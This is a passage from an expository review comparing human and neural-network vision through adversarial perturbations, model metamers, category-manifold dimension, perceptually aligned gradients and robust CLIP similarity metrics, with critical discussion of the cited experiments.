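Veerabadran and colleagues also asked why some networks' perturbations influence people more than others'. They compared convolutional networks, which build their response from small neighbouring patches of the image, with self-attention networks, which can relate any part of the image to any other. Both kinds were trained on the same data and had similar accuracy on ImageNet, at 86.3% and 86.6%.

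They first repeated the design of Experiment 4 with each kind of network separately. People chose the targeted version on 51.5% of trials with the convolutional networks and 52.5% with the self-attention networks, but the difference was not statistically reliable. In Experiment 5, they compared the two kinds directly. They perturbed two copies of a photograph towards the same category, one with each kind of network and both with a budget of 16, and asked 396 people which looked more like that category. People chose the self-attention version about 60 to 63% of the time.

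The proposed explanation concerns the networks' reliance on shape, which researchers measure with pictures that combine the outline of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People label this a cat, while many networks label it an elephant. The self-attention networks labeled the pictures by shape 46.9% of the time, and the convolutional networks 41.7%. Perturbations from the self-attention networks also contained more edges, often along the outlines of objects in the original photograph. People tended to choose the version with stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16.

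Reliance on shape is therefore a plausible predictor of transfer to people, but it has been poorly tested so far. The two kinds of network differ in many other ways, and the difference in their reliance on shape was small. The direct competition also lacked the safeguard of Experiment 4. Since both perturbations aimed at the same category, someone who picked the version with more visible structure would have favoured the self-attention networks without seeing anything cat-like in it. Veerabadran and colleagues found no differences in brightness or contrast, but that does not rule out a difference in edges. When people had to tell one target from another, the self-attention networks' advantage was only about one percentage point and might have been chance.

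### Shared features, different weights

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. People respond mostly to the main object and only slightly to the perturbation, while networks respond mostly to the perturbation. In Tversky's terms, people and networks share some features but weigh them differently. If that is right, the panda example does not show that GoogLeNet detected something human vision cannot.

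Experiment 4 makes it hard to argue that people treat all such perturbations as meaningless noise, because noise could not push answers towards "cat" and towards "truck" in the right pictures. Across Experiments 2 to 4, the pictures that influenced people more also tended to have more influence on a network that was not used to make them, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.29. These correlations are modest, so people and networks agree only loosely about which perturbations are persuasive.

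The gap in response strength is large. Veerabadran and colleagues note that inattention pulls people's scores towards 50%, but they consider this a minor factor, and a rough calculation supports them. For inattention alone to reduce a score of 85.3% to 52%, people would have to guess at random on about 94% of trials. The experiments also included trials with an obvious answer. In most experiments, the researchers excluded anyone who failed even one of these, and in the rest they excluded anyone who failed more than one.

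People may have been responding to faint changes in robust features, while the network's answer depended mostly on non-robust ones. An attack that pushes a picture towards "cat" may also slightly alter robust features, as in the randomly relabelled pictures. It could make an outline slightly more cat-like, too little to change what people would call the picture but enough to affect their choice when comparing pictures. The preference for perturbations with stronger edges fits this explanation.

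The deterministic relabelled set distinguished the two possibilities for networks because its visible features pointed to the wrong answer. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent experiment on people, so the paired pictures support the claim that people and networks share some features, but not the stronger claim that people use the non-robust features Ilyas and colleagues identified.

The result is also limited to perturbations made by attacking six networks at once and required to survive rotation and resizing. These requirements filter out weaknesses peculiar to one network, so the perturbations are more likely to reflect patterns that many systems learn from photographs. The result is therefore relevant to whether networks in general judge similarity differently from people, but it does not show how people respond to perturbations made for a single network, such as the one that made a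 network label a panda as a gibbon. The penalised perturbations that Nakkiran designed to fool only one network would make a useful comparison, since they should have no effect on people if this reasoning is correct.

Large budgets are a problem mainly for the brief-glimpse experiment. The shifts in Experiments 2 to 4 are averages over all four budgets, including 16, which is four times the budget researchers usually use for robust networks on ImageNet. But there was also an effect at a budget of 2, so it does not require visibly heavy perturbations. The effect is smaller without them, and at the smallest budget in Experiment 4 it was only about two percentage points.

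An effect that small needs independent replication, and no other group appears to have published a direct one between 2024 and 2026. The earlier experiment by Elsayed and colleagues is not independent, because Veerabadran and colleagues reused its data. A January 2024 correction to the Veerabadran paper concerned image credits and missing references, not the results. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) studies a related question, using images made at the boundaries between a network's categories to reveal and manipulate differences in how people perceive them. The evidence that faint perturbations affect people's judgments still comes from one team's experiments, although the samples were large and three different designs gave similar results.

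### What a system knows and what it shows

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, proposes a way to tell when a difference in behaviour reflects a deeper difference. He borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float unsupported than at one that rests on a surface. This suggests that they do know, and that their poor motor control had hidden it.

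Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should allow for such obstacles too. Researchers can blur a network's input to imitate human vision, or restrict people to the labels a network has. Sometimes people and networks need to be tested on different images. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops abruptly if the patch shrinks a little further. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, which looked like a basic difference, but other researchers found the same abrupt drop when they selected patches to suit the network.

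He presents the blurring layer of Elsayed and colleagues as a model of this approach, because the attacks that fooled networks with a humanlike eye also fooled people. Later evidence suggests the layer is less important, since Veerabadran and colleagues could not detect a reliably strong increase in the influence on people when they added it. The large perturbation budget, the brief exposure and the combination of many networks may explain most of the effect in the original experiment.

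The distinction fits the paired pictures well. A person can name an omelette correctly even though their visual system has picked up the trace of a cat, and comparing the pictures reveals this sensitivity, which ordinary naming hides. The distinction is less helpful with the weights. Poor motor control keeps a baby from holding on to the toy, but nothing similar seems to keep people from calling the perturbed omelette a cat. With a clear view and unlimited time, they still see an omelette. The small weight they give to the perturbation appears to be part of how they judge what things look like, and so part of their competence.

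Firestone also describes networks that classified images by texture until researchers trained them on pictures in which texture no longer indicated the category. The networks then classified by shape. He takes this to show that they could always have done so, but that their original training had not required it. But training changes the weights from which a network computes its answers. The retrained networks therefore show that a network of that design can learn to favour shape, as people do. With their original weights, the networks still classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

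## Images that a network treats as the same and people do not

Adversarial examples can't show what a network ignores. For example, a device that labels every picture "bright" or "dark" by its average pixel value is robust, because small perturbations rarely change the label, but it gives a snowfield and a sheet of pale static the same label. To find such a failure, researchers have to vary the image while holding the network's response fixed.

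Every network has to ignore much of the information in an image. People do too, so the test is whether networks ignore the same things. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet takes in 150,528 numbers, and its second-to-last layer puts out 2,048. An image can typically vary in more than 148,000 independent directions without changing any of those 2,048. The human eye has three kinds of colour sensor, so physically different mixtures of light can look identical, and vision scientists call such stimuli metamers. People can also mistake one whole scene for another. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), people see a scene and later a generated version of it, and the researchers take the answer "same" as a sign that the two left matching impressions.

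In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested vision and hearing networks using model metamers, which are synthetic inputs that produce nearly the same activity in a network as a given natural input. If a network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognise its metamers.

Passing the metamer test is logically separate from being robust. A robust network gives the label "dog" to every image that people can't tell from a photograph of a dog. In a network that passes the metamer test, only images in which people also see a dog produce the same activity as that photograph. The bright-or-dark device does well on robustness but badly on the metamer test. A layer that copies its input passes the metamer test, because only the original photograph produces the same activity, even if the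 classifier on top of the layer is fragile.

### Turning noise into a match

To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues fed a photograph to a network and recorded the activity $A$ at one stage. They then fed in random noise, recorded its activity $A'$ at the same stage, and adjusted the noise by gradient descent to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

The search for a matching input took 24,000 steps, with the network's weights held fixed. Each stage of these networks computes its activity only from the stage before, so two inputs that produce the same activity at one stage also match at every later stage and get the same label. Their activity at earlier stages can differ, so metamers (inputs matched in this way) can vary more when they are matched at a later stage.

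The search never matches the activity perfectly. Feather and colleagues therefore kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as its original and if the two matched much better, on three separate measures, than random pairs of training examples did.

People in the metamer experiments were asked to name what they saw or heard, not to spot differences. Training a network only to name objects does not require it to preserve the exact colour of a background, so a person could easily tell the network's metamer from the original even if the person and the network recognised objects in the same way.

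In the image task, people saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked one of 16 icons, such as a bear, a bicycle or a knife. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. In the listening task, they heard a two-second clip of speech and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 words, so random guessing would be correct about 0.13% of the time. In earlier laboratory tests, people had scored about 89% on natural images and 86% on natural speech.

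### Recognition falls with depth

Most metamers from the networks' early stages look or sound much like the originals, and people recognised them. People's recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last stages, in all ten standard image networks and both standard speech networks. Many of the late-stage images look like static, and the late-stage sounds resemble noise. The networks recognised their own metamers about as well as the originals.

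People's wrong answers to the late metamers showed no reliable pattern either. In Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people could use the colours and repeated shapes in the nonsense patterns as clues, but the late metamers apparently contain no such clues.

Feather and colleagues then checked several possible causes. Neither larger training sets nor training without labels solved the problem, even though the four networks they trained without labels had learned to ignore the differences between altered copies of the same picture. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks trained with and without labels, but both kinds of network fail the metamer test. Training on pictures with misleading textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not detectably change how well people recognised the metamers. The mismatch is therefore not simply due to the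 reliance on texture that may explain why some perturbations influence people more than others.

### What adversarial training changes

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found signs that adversarially trained networks ignore different things than standard networks do. Using the same procedure as Ilyas and colleagues, they altered one photograph to match a network's features for a second. With a standard network, the result still looked like the first photograph. With an adversarially trained network, it looked broadly like the second, even when that photograph belonged to a category the network had never been trained on.

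The researchers also limited how far the starting photograph could change. Small changes brought a standard network's activity close to the target, but a robust network's activity came close only when the permitted change was much larger than the limit used in its training. Adversarial training uses only tiny perturbations, so this was evidence that it also affects how a network responds to large ones. However, the researchers themselves judged by eye how closely the images resembled each other.

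Feather and colleagues tested people and found that metamers from all five adversarially trained image networks were more recognisable than those from standard networks. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect, so the benefit depends on choosing perturbations that mislead the network.

They also considered whether adversarial training merely makes metamers smoother. When they penalised differences between neighbouring pixels during the search, people recognised a standard network's metamers better than before, but still not as well as those of an adversarially trained network.

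The speech networks first convert sound into a cochleagram, a map of how loud each frequency is at each moment, which imitates the inner ear. Training them against perturbations of the raw sound usually helped, but training against perturbations of the cochleagram helped more. Both methods make a network robust, so this is further evidence that the choice of perturbations matters.

Even with adversarial training, metamers from the late stages of every network tested remained less recognisable to people than natural images or sounds. Limiting people to 16 choices also makes the image networks' metamers seem more recognisable than they are, because a person can pick "bird" for a badly distorted picture without seeing much of a bird.

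### Robust networks with unrecognisable metamers

If robustness itself made metamers recognisable, more robust networks should have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 image networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and was not statistically significant, though a sample of 25 could easily miss a moderate relationship.

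A comparison between two modified versions of AlexNet is more convincing. Many networks shrink their internal images by keeping only some of the values without smoothing first, which can turn fine stripes into false coarse ones. Feather and colleagues reduced this effect, called aliasing, in one AlexNet. In the other, they used fixed filters modelled on the first visual area of the primate brain as the first stage, and added noise to the filters' responses during training. Both networks were about equally robust, and more robust than an ordinary AlexNet, but people recognised far more of the metamers from the network with less aliasing.

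The improvement was mostly at the intermediate stages, with little at the last ones. Reducing aliasing evidently removed some of the network's invariances that people do not share, without making it more robust than the other version. As with the bright-or-dark device, a network's resistance to small perturbations does not determine which large changes it ignores.

Other common measures of a network's quality were no better at predicting whether people would recognise its metamers. Networks that classified drawings, silhouettes and corrupted photographs well did not have more recognisable metamers, and how well a network predicted brain activity was at most weakly related to how recognisable its metamers were.

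### Invariances peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues also gave each network's metamers to the other networks. Most did not recognise metamers made from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50, but they did better with metamers from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 stages of image networks and 144 stages of speech networks, how well people recognised a stage's metamers correlated strongly with how well other networks recognised them.

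So a large part of what a standard network ignores is specific to that network. A ResNet-50 treats the static and the bird as alike, but most other networks, like people, do not. The metamers are therefore not evidence that all networks share one similarity structure that differs from people's.

This is compatible with the transfer of adversarial examples, which suggests that networks have much in common, because networks can rely on many of the same patterns and still differ in what they disregard. A perturbation transfers if it disrupts another network's response to an otherwise intact photograph. A late metamer starts as noise, so another network will label it "bird" only if the patterns that the search produced for the first network are also enough evidence for the second.

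The results suggest that adversarial training works by removing some of these peculiar invariances. If it had replaced them with new ones of the same kind, other networks would not have recognised the metamers better. Zanca (2025) reports that metamers made to match several networks at once are also easier to recognise. This fits the same explanation, though matching more networks also leaves the image less room to differ from the original, which might by itself make it easier to recognise.

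Individual people may have peculiar invariances too. Nobody can check this directly, because making a person's metamers in the same way would require access to the activity and connections of that person's brain. Feather and colleagues argue that such invariances are not inevitable in a system that recognises things, since changes to a network's training or design can reduce them. They also suggest that brains may recognise an object without discarding information such as its pose. Brains may store pose and identity separately, so that a person can name a chair from any angle and still know which way it faces.

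### Searching without gradients

A search that starts from noise finds only some of the images a network treats as the same. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) looked for images that preserve the response of one output unit, such as the one for "cup", but are as far as possible from a reference image. They measured that distance in pixels, at a middle stage of the network, or at a late one. To find the images, they used an image generator trained on naturalistic pictures and an evolutionary method that tries a batch of images, keeps the best and varies them.

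A metamer preserves the activity of a whole stage of the network, while these stretched images preserve only one output and may change everything else. Some of them therefore have large changes in lighting, texture or pose.

Twenty-five people saw the stretched images for 50 milliseconds each and chose among 12 categories. They recognised the images made with a robust ResNet-50 better than those made with a standard one. The robust network's images were easiest to recognise when the search had stretched the pixels and hardest when it had stretched the late stage. The pattern was nearly reversed for the standard network, whose late-stage images were the most recognisable, so the robust network's advantage shrank with depth.

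Tausani and colleagues also made metamers from the same photographs and tested other networks on both kinds of image. The table shows how often standard networks recognised them.

| Network used to make the images | Stage | Metamers | Stretched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pixels | 99.9% | 39.7% |
| Standard | Middle | 93.9% | 47.6% |
| Standard | Late | 31.0% | 77.9% |
| Robust | Pixels | 99.8% | 84.3% |
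| Robust | Middle | 99.7% | 72.2% |
| Robust | Late | 99.4% | 72.1% |

The two methods suggest opposite conclusions about the standard network's late stage. This may be partly because the image generator tends to produce naturalistic pictures, which keeps the search away from static. The standard network's late metamers in this comparison were also poor matches, with an average late-stage distance of 357 from the originals, compared with 385 between two photographs of the same category. Feather and colleagues checked their metamers more strictly, so theirs are better evidence of what information that stage discards.

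Both methods found that robust networks' invariances are closer to people's. Even with a generator that favours natural images, the standard network accepted pictures that people found harder to recognise. The decline with depth may be less general. When the researchers repeated the search with a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations instead of $\ell_2$ ones, other networks trained the same way recognised the late-stage images at least as well as the pixel-stage ones. The researchers did not test those images on people.

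*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) used a robust ResNet-50 only to choose the directions in which to change a photograph, and used people's answers to set how far to change it. Each of eight people saw an original and an altered version, then one of the two again, and said whether it was the original or the altered one. A program made the next change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake, until it found the point at which that person could just see a difference.

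People tolerated larger changes to the texture statistics of the network's first layer than to those of its middle and late layers. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches human vision worse at the low level. Feather and colleagues found the worst mismatch at the late stages, but both findings could be true because the experiments address different questions. Kamao and colleagues changed the network's response and measured when people noticed, so their test, like an adversarial example, reveals changes that affect the network but that people miss. A network could be too sensitive to low-level detail and also discard too much information at its late stages. The comparison covers only texture statistics and pictures that people saw in their peripheral vision.

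### How many dimensions a category fills

A metamer matches a single photograph, but Salvatore and colleagues considered all the images that a network confidently puts in one category. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that category. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the samples they made from noise filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of image space.

That figure is a participation ratio, which measures how evenly a set of images varies in different directions. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$th principal direction,

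$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The participation ratio for three directions with equal variance is 3²/3 = 3. For a hundred directions, one with a variance of 100 and the rest with a variance of 1, it is 199²/10,099, or about 3.9. The images vary in all hundred directions, but the ratio gives little weight to those with small variance. For photographs in one CIFAR-10 category, it is about 10, because most of the variation lies in a few broad patterns of light and colour.

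The second measure uses the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, $r_1$ and $r_2$. When a set has many dimensions, most of the volume of any neighbourhood is near its edge, so the two distances are almost equal. In a set with $d$ dimensions, the typical ratio $r_2/r_1$ is about $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.035 for 20 dimensions and 1.001 for 500. By this measure, the set of photographs in one category has about 20 dimensions, and the set of the standard network's images has at least 500. The method underestimates high dimensions unless it has a very large number of samples.

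### From dimension to closeness

Salvatore and colleagues argue that these high dimensions cause adversarial examples. If the images that a network calls "cat" fill almost all of image space, then every picture of a dog lies close to one of them.

Imagine a fly in a room. Its distance from a fixed point depends on three coordinates, its distance from a vertical wire on two, and its distance from a wall on only one. Every dimension that a set fills removes one way of being far from it. Salvatore and colleagues worked this out for a random point and a randomly placed ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$:

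$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}^2\big] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2$$

The squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so each dimension the ellipsoid doesn't fill adds 1/6 to the first term. With 3,072 dimensions in all, the first term is about 510 if the ellipsoid fills ten of them and 2 if it fills 3,060. The second term is the distance that remains when the ellipsoid, whose effective radius is $R$, is too small to reach the point.

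That second term matters because high dimension alone does not make a set close to other images. A tiny ball around one photograph of a cat extends in all 3,072 dimensions and has the highest possible participation ratio, but it is far from every photograph of a dog. In the researchers' example, with radii chosen to match the estimated volume of a standard network's set, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. That is still a distance of about 7, roughly four times the longest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows. The example explains why higher dimension should bring a category closer, but not why it should be close enough for an attacker to reach.

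### Gibberish as a control

Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They collected images that CLIP scored at least 0.6 for how well they fit texts such as "a photo of a bedroom". The participation ratio of these images, a measure of their dimension, was above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. To test whether the text's meaning mattered, they repeated the search with a string of random letters. The images again looked like static, and their dimension was indistinguishable from that of the bedroom images.

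The control shows that the high dimension reflects how easily the search can raise CLIP's score for any text, not something specific to one concept. It also makes "CLIP's concept of a bedroom" a doubtful name for the set. Photographs that fit a simple caption usually score only about 0.3, so the threshold of 0.6 would exclude typical photographs of bedrooms. The experiment does establish that CLIP scores some static much higher than real photographs of bedrooms.

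### Results across 18 networks

If high dimension causes vulnerability, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional categories. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives examples from four of these networks. The researchers themselves judged which samples were recognisable.

| Accuracy under attack | Participation ratio | Samples |
|---|---|---|
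| 0% | About 3,060 on average | Static |
| 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Not recognisable |
| 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | These two recognisable |
| 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | These three recognisable |

A network can therefore resist many attacks while still classifying an image close to static as a frog. This fits Feather and colleagues' finding that robustness does not guarantee humanlike invariance. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation in the sampled images matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance. ImageNet networks followed the same trend, and samples from the most robust ones began to show textures and parts of objects.

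Second, the researchers correctly predicted that the search would have to move further from noise to reach a category with fewer dimensions. The squared distance rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional categories to about 600 for the lowest. Starting from photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances but ranked the networks in much the same way.

However, the two predictions are not independent, because dimension and distance both partly measure how easily a network can be made confident. The search starts from random noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 dimensions. If a slight change is enough to make a standard network 90% confident, the finished images are still almost pure noise and keep its dimension. When a large change is needed, the images lose some of that variation.

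This also leaves open whether the lower dimension causes robustness or results from it. It may be a result, because adversarial training directly prevents small changes from having large effects, so the search has to go further. Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features can't explain why the whole set shrinks, but a network that no longer relies on fragile patterns would need larger visible changes before it became confident, which could shrink the set.

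The fixed threshold also complicates the comparison, because standard networks are often at least 95% confident about photographs, while robust ones are typically only 60 to 70% confident about photographs they label correctly. A threshold of 90% therefore requires images that a robust network classifies with more confidence than ordinary photographs. A lower threshold would let the search stop sooner and would probably raise the dimension measured for robust networks.

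### If people judged noisy pictures too

The figures of 10 and 20 leave out the drawings and noisy pictures that people also recognise. How much this matters depends on how dimension is measured.

In the strict mathematical sense, the set of images that people see as a dog and the set that a network classifies as a dog have the same number of dimensions, 3,072. If people see a dog in a photograph, they still see one after a sufficiently small change to its pixels in any of the 3,072 directions. The same is true of every network, robust or not, because its confidence changes gradually as the pixels change. The sets differ in how far they extend in each direction.

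The nearest-neighbour estimate is therefore weak evidence of a gap. Adding one faintly noisy copy of each photograph would barely change it, since the nearest neighbours would still be other photographs. But a thousand noisy copies of each would become one another's nearest neighbours, all at nearly the same distance, and the estimate would jump into the hundreds or higher. The result also depends on how researchers sample the images that the network treats as the same. Tausani and colleagues collected 500 stretched images for each of three stages, all preserving the response of a robust network's unit for chickadees, which are small birds. The nearest-neighbour estimate for these images was only 10 to 30 dimensions, about the same as for photographs, although it took 230 to 340 principal components to capture 95% of the variance. The estimate may well be too low because there were so few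 samples, but the number of dimensions found depends heavily on the method.

The participation ratio is harder to upset, because faint noise hardly affects it. Suppose we add noise to photographs with a participation ratio of 10, and the noise has $q$ times the photographs' own variance, spread evenly over all the pixel values. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{(1+q)^2}{\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{(1+q)^2 - 1}{3072}}$$

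| Noise added to the photographs | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Up to 8/255 per pixel value ($q$ about 0.005) | 10.1 |
| As much variance as the photographs ($q = 1$) | 40 |
| About four times as much ($q = 4.2$) | 250 |
| About 280 times as much | 3,060 |

If people judged noisy pictures and drawings, the gap between the figure of 10 for people and 3,060 for standard networks would shrink somewhat but remain very large. Noisy pictures would not bring the figure for people near 3,060, because nobody could see a dog through noise with 280 times the variance of the picture. Drawings would not either, because a ratio that high requires almost as much variation in the finest detail as in broad areas of light and dark, which static has and drawings lack.

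The gap is much less certain for robust networks. Their average participation ratio of about 250 is 25 times that of photographs, but only about six times that of photographs with an equal amount of noise, many of which people can probably still recognise, even at 32 by 32 pixels. The most robust network in the table had a ratio of 80 for deer, twice that of the noisy photographs. A fair comparison would run the same search from noise with a person in place of the network, stopping as soon as the person was confident of seeing a deer. The resulting pictures would keep as much static as the person could tolerate, and their participation ratio would almost certainly be higher than 10, the figure for photographs.

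## Images made with adversarially trained networks and shown to people

An attack on a standard network adds what looks like noise to people. An attack on an adversarially trained network often produces something people recognise if it is allowed to change the image enough, and researchers have used such images to change what people report seeing. These results are the strongest evidence that adversarial training brings networks closer to human perception.

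### Gradients that look like objects

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, displayed the gradient of the loss as a picture to show which pixels most affect the network's answer. The picture looked like noise for standard networks, but for robust networks it followed edges and other recognisable parts of the object, even though the researchers had only rescaled and clipped the values.

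They also attacked standard and robust networks with perturbation budgets far larger than those used in training. Pictures made with the standard ones looked like grainy versions of the originals, while those made with the robust ones often looked like members of another category. Researchers call both effects "perceptually aligned gradients". Tsipras and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and described these experiments as exploratory.

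An artificial problem in the same paper suggests why the gradients become cleaner. One strong feature, always +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. Thousands of weak features are mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1, but their means are shifted slightly towards the label. If there are 10,000 weak features and each mean is shifted by 0.04, a single weak feature gives the right label only 51.6% of the time, while the average of all of them is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.08 can shift all the weak features' means to the wrong side while barely changing the strong feature.

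Standard training therefore spreads its weights over the weak features, while adversarial training relies on the strong one, which is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this setting, any classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered data can reach at most 19% under attack. The gradient of a linear classifier's score is its list of weights, so the standard classifier's gradient would look like noise and the robust one's like a single clear mark.

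This explains why a robust network's gradient should be less cluttered, but not why people should recognise what remains. Tsipras and colleagues argue that people ignore the permitted perturbations, so a network that learns to ignore them too becomes more like people. That is plausible for small changes, but experiments on people are needed to test whether it extends to large ones.

### Changing what people report seeing

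Gaziv and colleagues ran such an experiment with the nine categories of restricted ImageNet: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. They altered photographs using four ResNet-50 networks, one with standard training and three with adversarial training at $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 10. In the disruption experiment, they searched for the change that most increased the network's loss for the correct category. In the targeted experiment, they pushed each photograph towards each of the other eight categories in turn.

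The researchers focused on changes with a length of up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and the researchers estimate that random noise of length 30 does not affect which category people report. But 30 is a large budget compared with those in most research on adversarial examples, and people can see changes this large. Spread evenly, a change of length 30 shifts every pixel value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps, whereas an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows a length of only about 12 in images of this size.

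The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine labelled buttons. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle. The researchers used mistakes on these trials to estimate how often each person answered at random, and corrected the results for random answers.

When images were changed at a budget of 30 using the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's reports no longer named the original category. In the targeted experiment, 60% of reports named the category the researchers had chosen in advance, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Changes made with the standard network had very little effect on whether people named the original category and no effect on how often they named the chosen one.

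In another control, the researchers blended each photograph with a real one from the target category, limiting the change to the same length. At a limit of 30, this moves a typical photograph a little less than a quarter of the way to the other, and people's reports stayed at the baseline rate. This shows that the robust network's changes were more efficient than blending.

The disruption hardly changed with viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so hurried viewing does not explain it. Targeting also worked on photographs from the internet and social media (55%) and even on random noise (70%), although many of the images made from noise were unconvincing. People had to choose one of nine animals, so they may have chosen "frog" for an image that only vaguely resembled one because the other options fit even worse.

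Gaziv and colleagues then targeted animal categories that the network's output did not include. They altered images to move the network's internal features towards the average for 60 photographs of the new animal. People still tended to report that animal, though less often on average. The researchers could also target two categories at once, such as frog and bird, and people's answers were often split between them.

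Calling these pictures adversarial examples for people would be misleading. In the experiment, "frog" counts as an error because the picture began as a photograph of a dog, but someone who sees a frog's outline drawn over the dog may be describing the picture accurately. Gaziv and colleagues call the changes "wormholes" between categories. It is surprising that such small changes can alter the category people choose, and that a network trained only on much smaller changes can find them.

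### What steering implies about category boundaries

Successful steering shows that people and robust networks share some directions of change, but not that they draw the boundary between frogs and dogs in the same place. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, and point out that a partial correspondence between two systems is enough for such effects to transfer.

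A simple model shows how a network's attacks could work on people even if the network and people often disagree. Suppose a network and a person each decide between "frog" and "dog" from a weighted sum of pixel values, and their weights point in directions 60 degrees apart. A change along the network's direction moves the person's sum half as much as an equally long change along the person's own direction. If a picture is equally far from both boundaries, the network's attack will therefore also change the person's answer once it is twice as large as the change needed to fool the network. But if pictures were spread evenly in every direction around the point where the boundaries cross, the network and the person would give different answers for a third of them.

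Gaziv and colleagues found that people typically needed about twice as large a change as a robust network for the same amount of disruption. In the model, this ratio corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and disagreement about a third of images, but the real figures may differ because neither human vision nor a deep network is a weighted sum of pixels. The model still shows that substantial disagreement is compatible with both the success of steering and the larger changes it requires in people. These two findings are also good evidence of some real agreement, because two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions are almost exactly at right angles.

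In the targeted experiment, about 40% of reports did not name the target, although the attack had presumably changed the robust network's answer to the target in nearly every case. Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge that robust networks may predict wormholes that don't exist for people and miss others that do. Steering also tests only images along one network's gradient, so it provides little evidence about how the network and people would classify other images.

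### Which of two pictures is more alike

Researchers can test judgements of similarity more directly by showing people a reference image and two others, and asking which of the two is more like the reference. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, compared networks with people on two collections of such judgements. NIGHTS contains synthetic images that differ in such things as pose, colour, shape and the number of objects. BAPPS contains small patches of photographs distorted in various ways.

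CLIP turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, and the usual measure of how similar it makes two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

$$\mathrm{sim}(x_1,x_2) = \frac{\phi(x_1)\cdot\phi(x_2)}{\lVert\phi(x_1)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x_2)\rVert}$$

The network's choice is the image with the higher similarity to the reference. To make CLIP robust, the researchers continued its training on ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255 per pixel value. One of their two methods uses no labels and minimises

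$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert \phi_{\mathrm{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta) \rVert_2^2$$

so that the new network's output for a perturbed image stays close to the original network's output for the unperturbed one. They did the same with DINO, a network that learns from images without labels.

The table gives the percentage of NIGHTS judgements on which the network agreed with people, before and after further training on human judgements from the same collection. In the attacked columns, a perturbation of up to 4/255 was added to the reference image.

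| Network | Agreement | Attacked | Agreement after training on human judgements | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional | 87.2% | 0.0% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| The same, made robust | 90.6% | 74.3% | 95.3% | 85.6% |
| CLIP, transformer | 85.1% | 0.0% | 94.8% | 0.5% |
| The same, made robust | 91.1% | 71.8% | 95.3% | 80.8% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 94.5% | 3.6% |
| The same, made robust | 90.9% | 72.2% | 95.0% | 78.2% |

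Before any training on human judgements, every robust network agreed with people more often than its standard counterpart. On BAPPS, the transformer's agreement rose from 69.1% to 74.1%. This is surprising because robust networks usually do worse than standard ones on unaltered images, and these were less accurate at classification. Extra training on ImageNet can't explain the gain, because without perturbations the original network already satisfies the label-free objective perfectly, so training would change nothing.

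The robust networks' advantage on NIGHTS nearly disappeared once both kinds of network had trained on human judgements. This suggests that standard CLIP already had most of what it needed to match people's choices but weighted it wrongly, although the training made small adjustments throughout the network and did not only reweight finished features. On BAPPS, which was not used in the extra training, the robust networks kept a lead of two to four points.

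Standard CLIP can learn to agree with people on 95% of unaltered comparisons and still reverse almost every choice after an adversarial change that people hardly notice. Two systems can evidently agree about which photographs are alike but almost always disagree about slightly altered versions of them.

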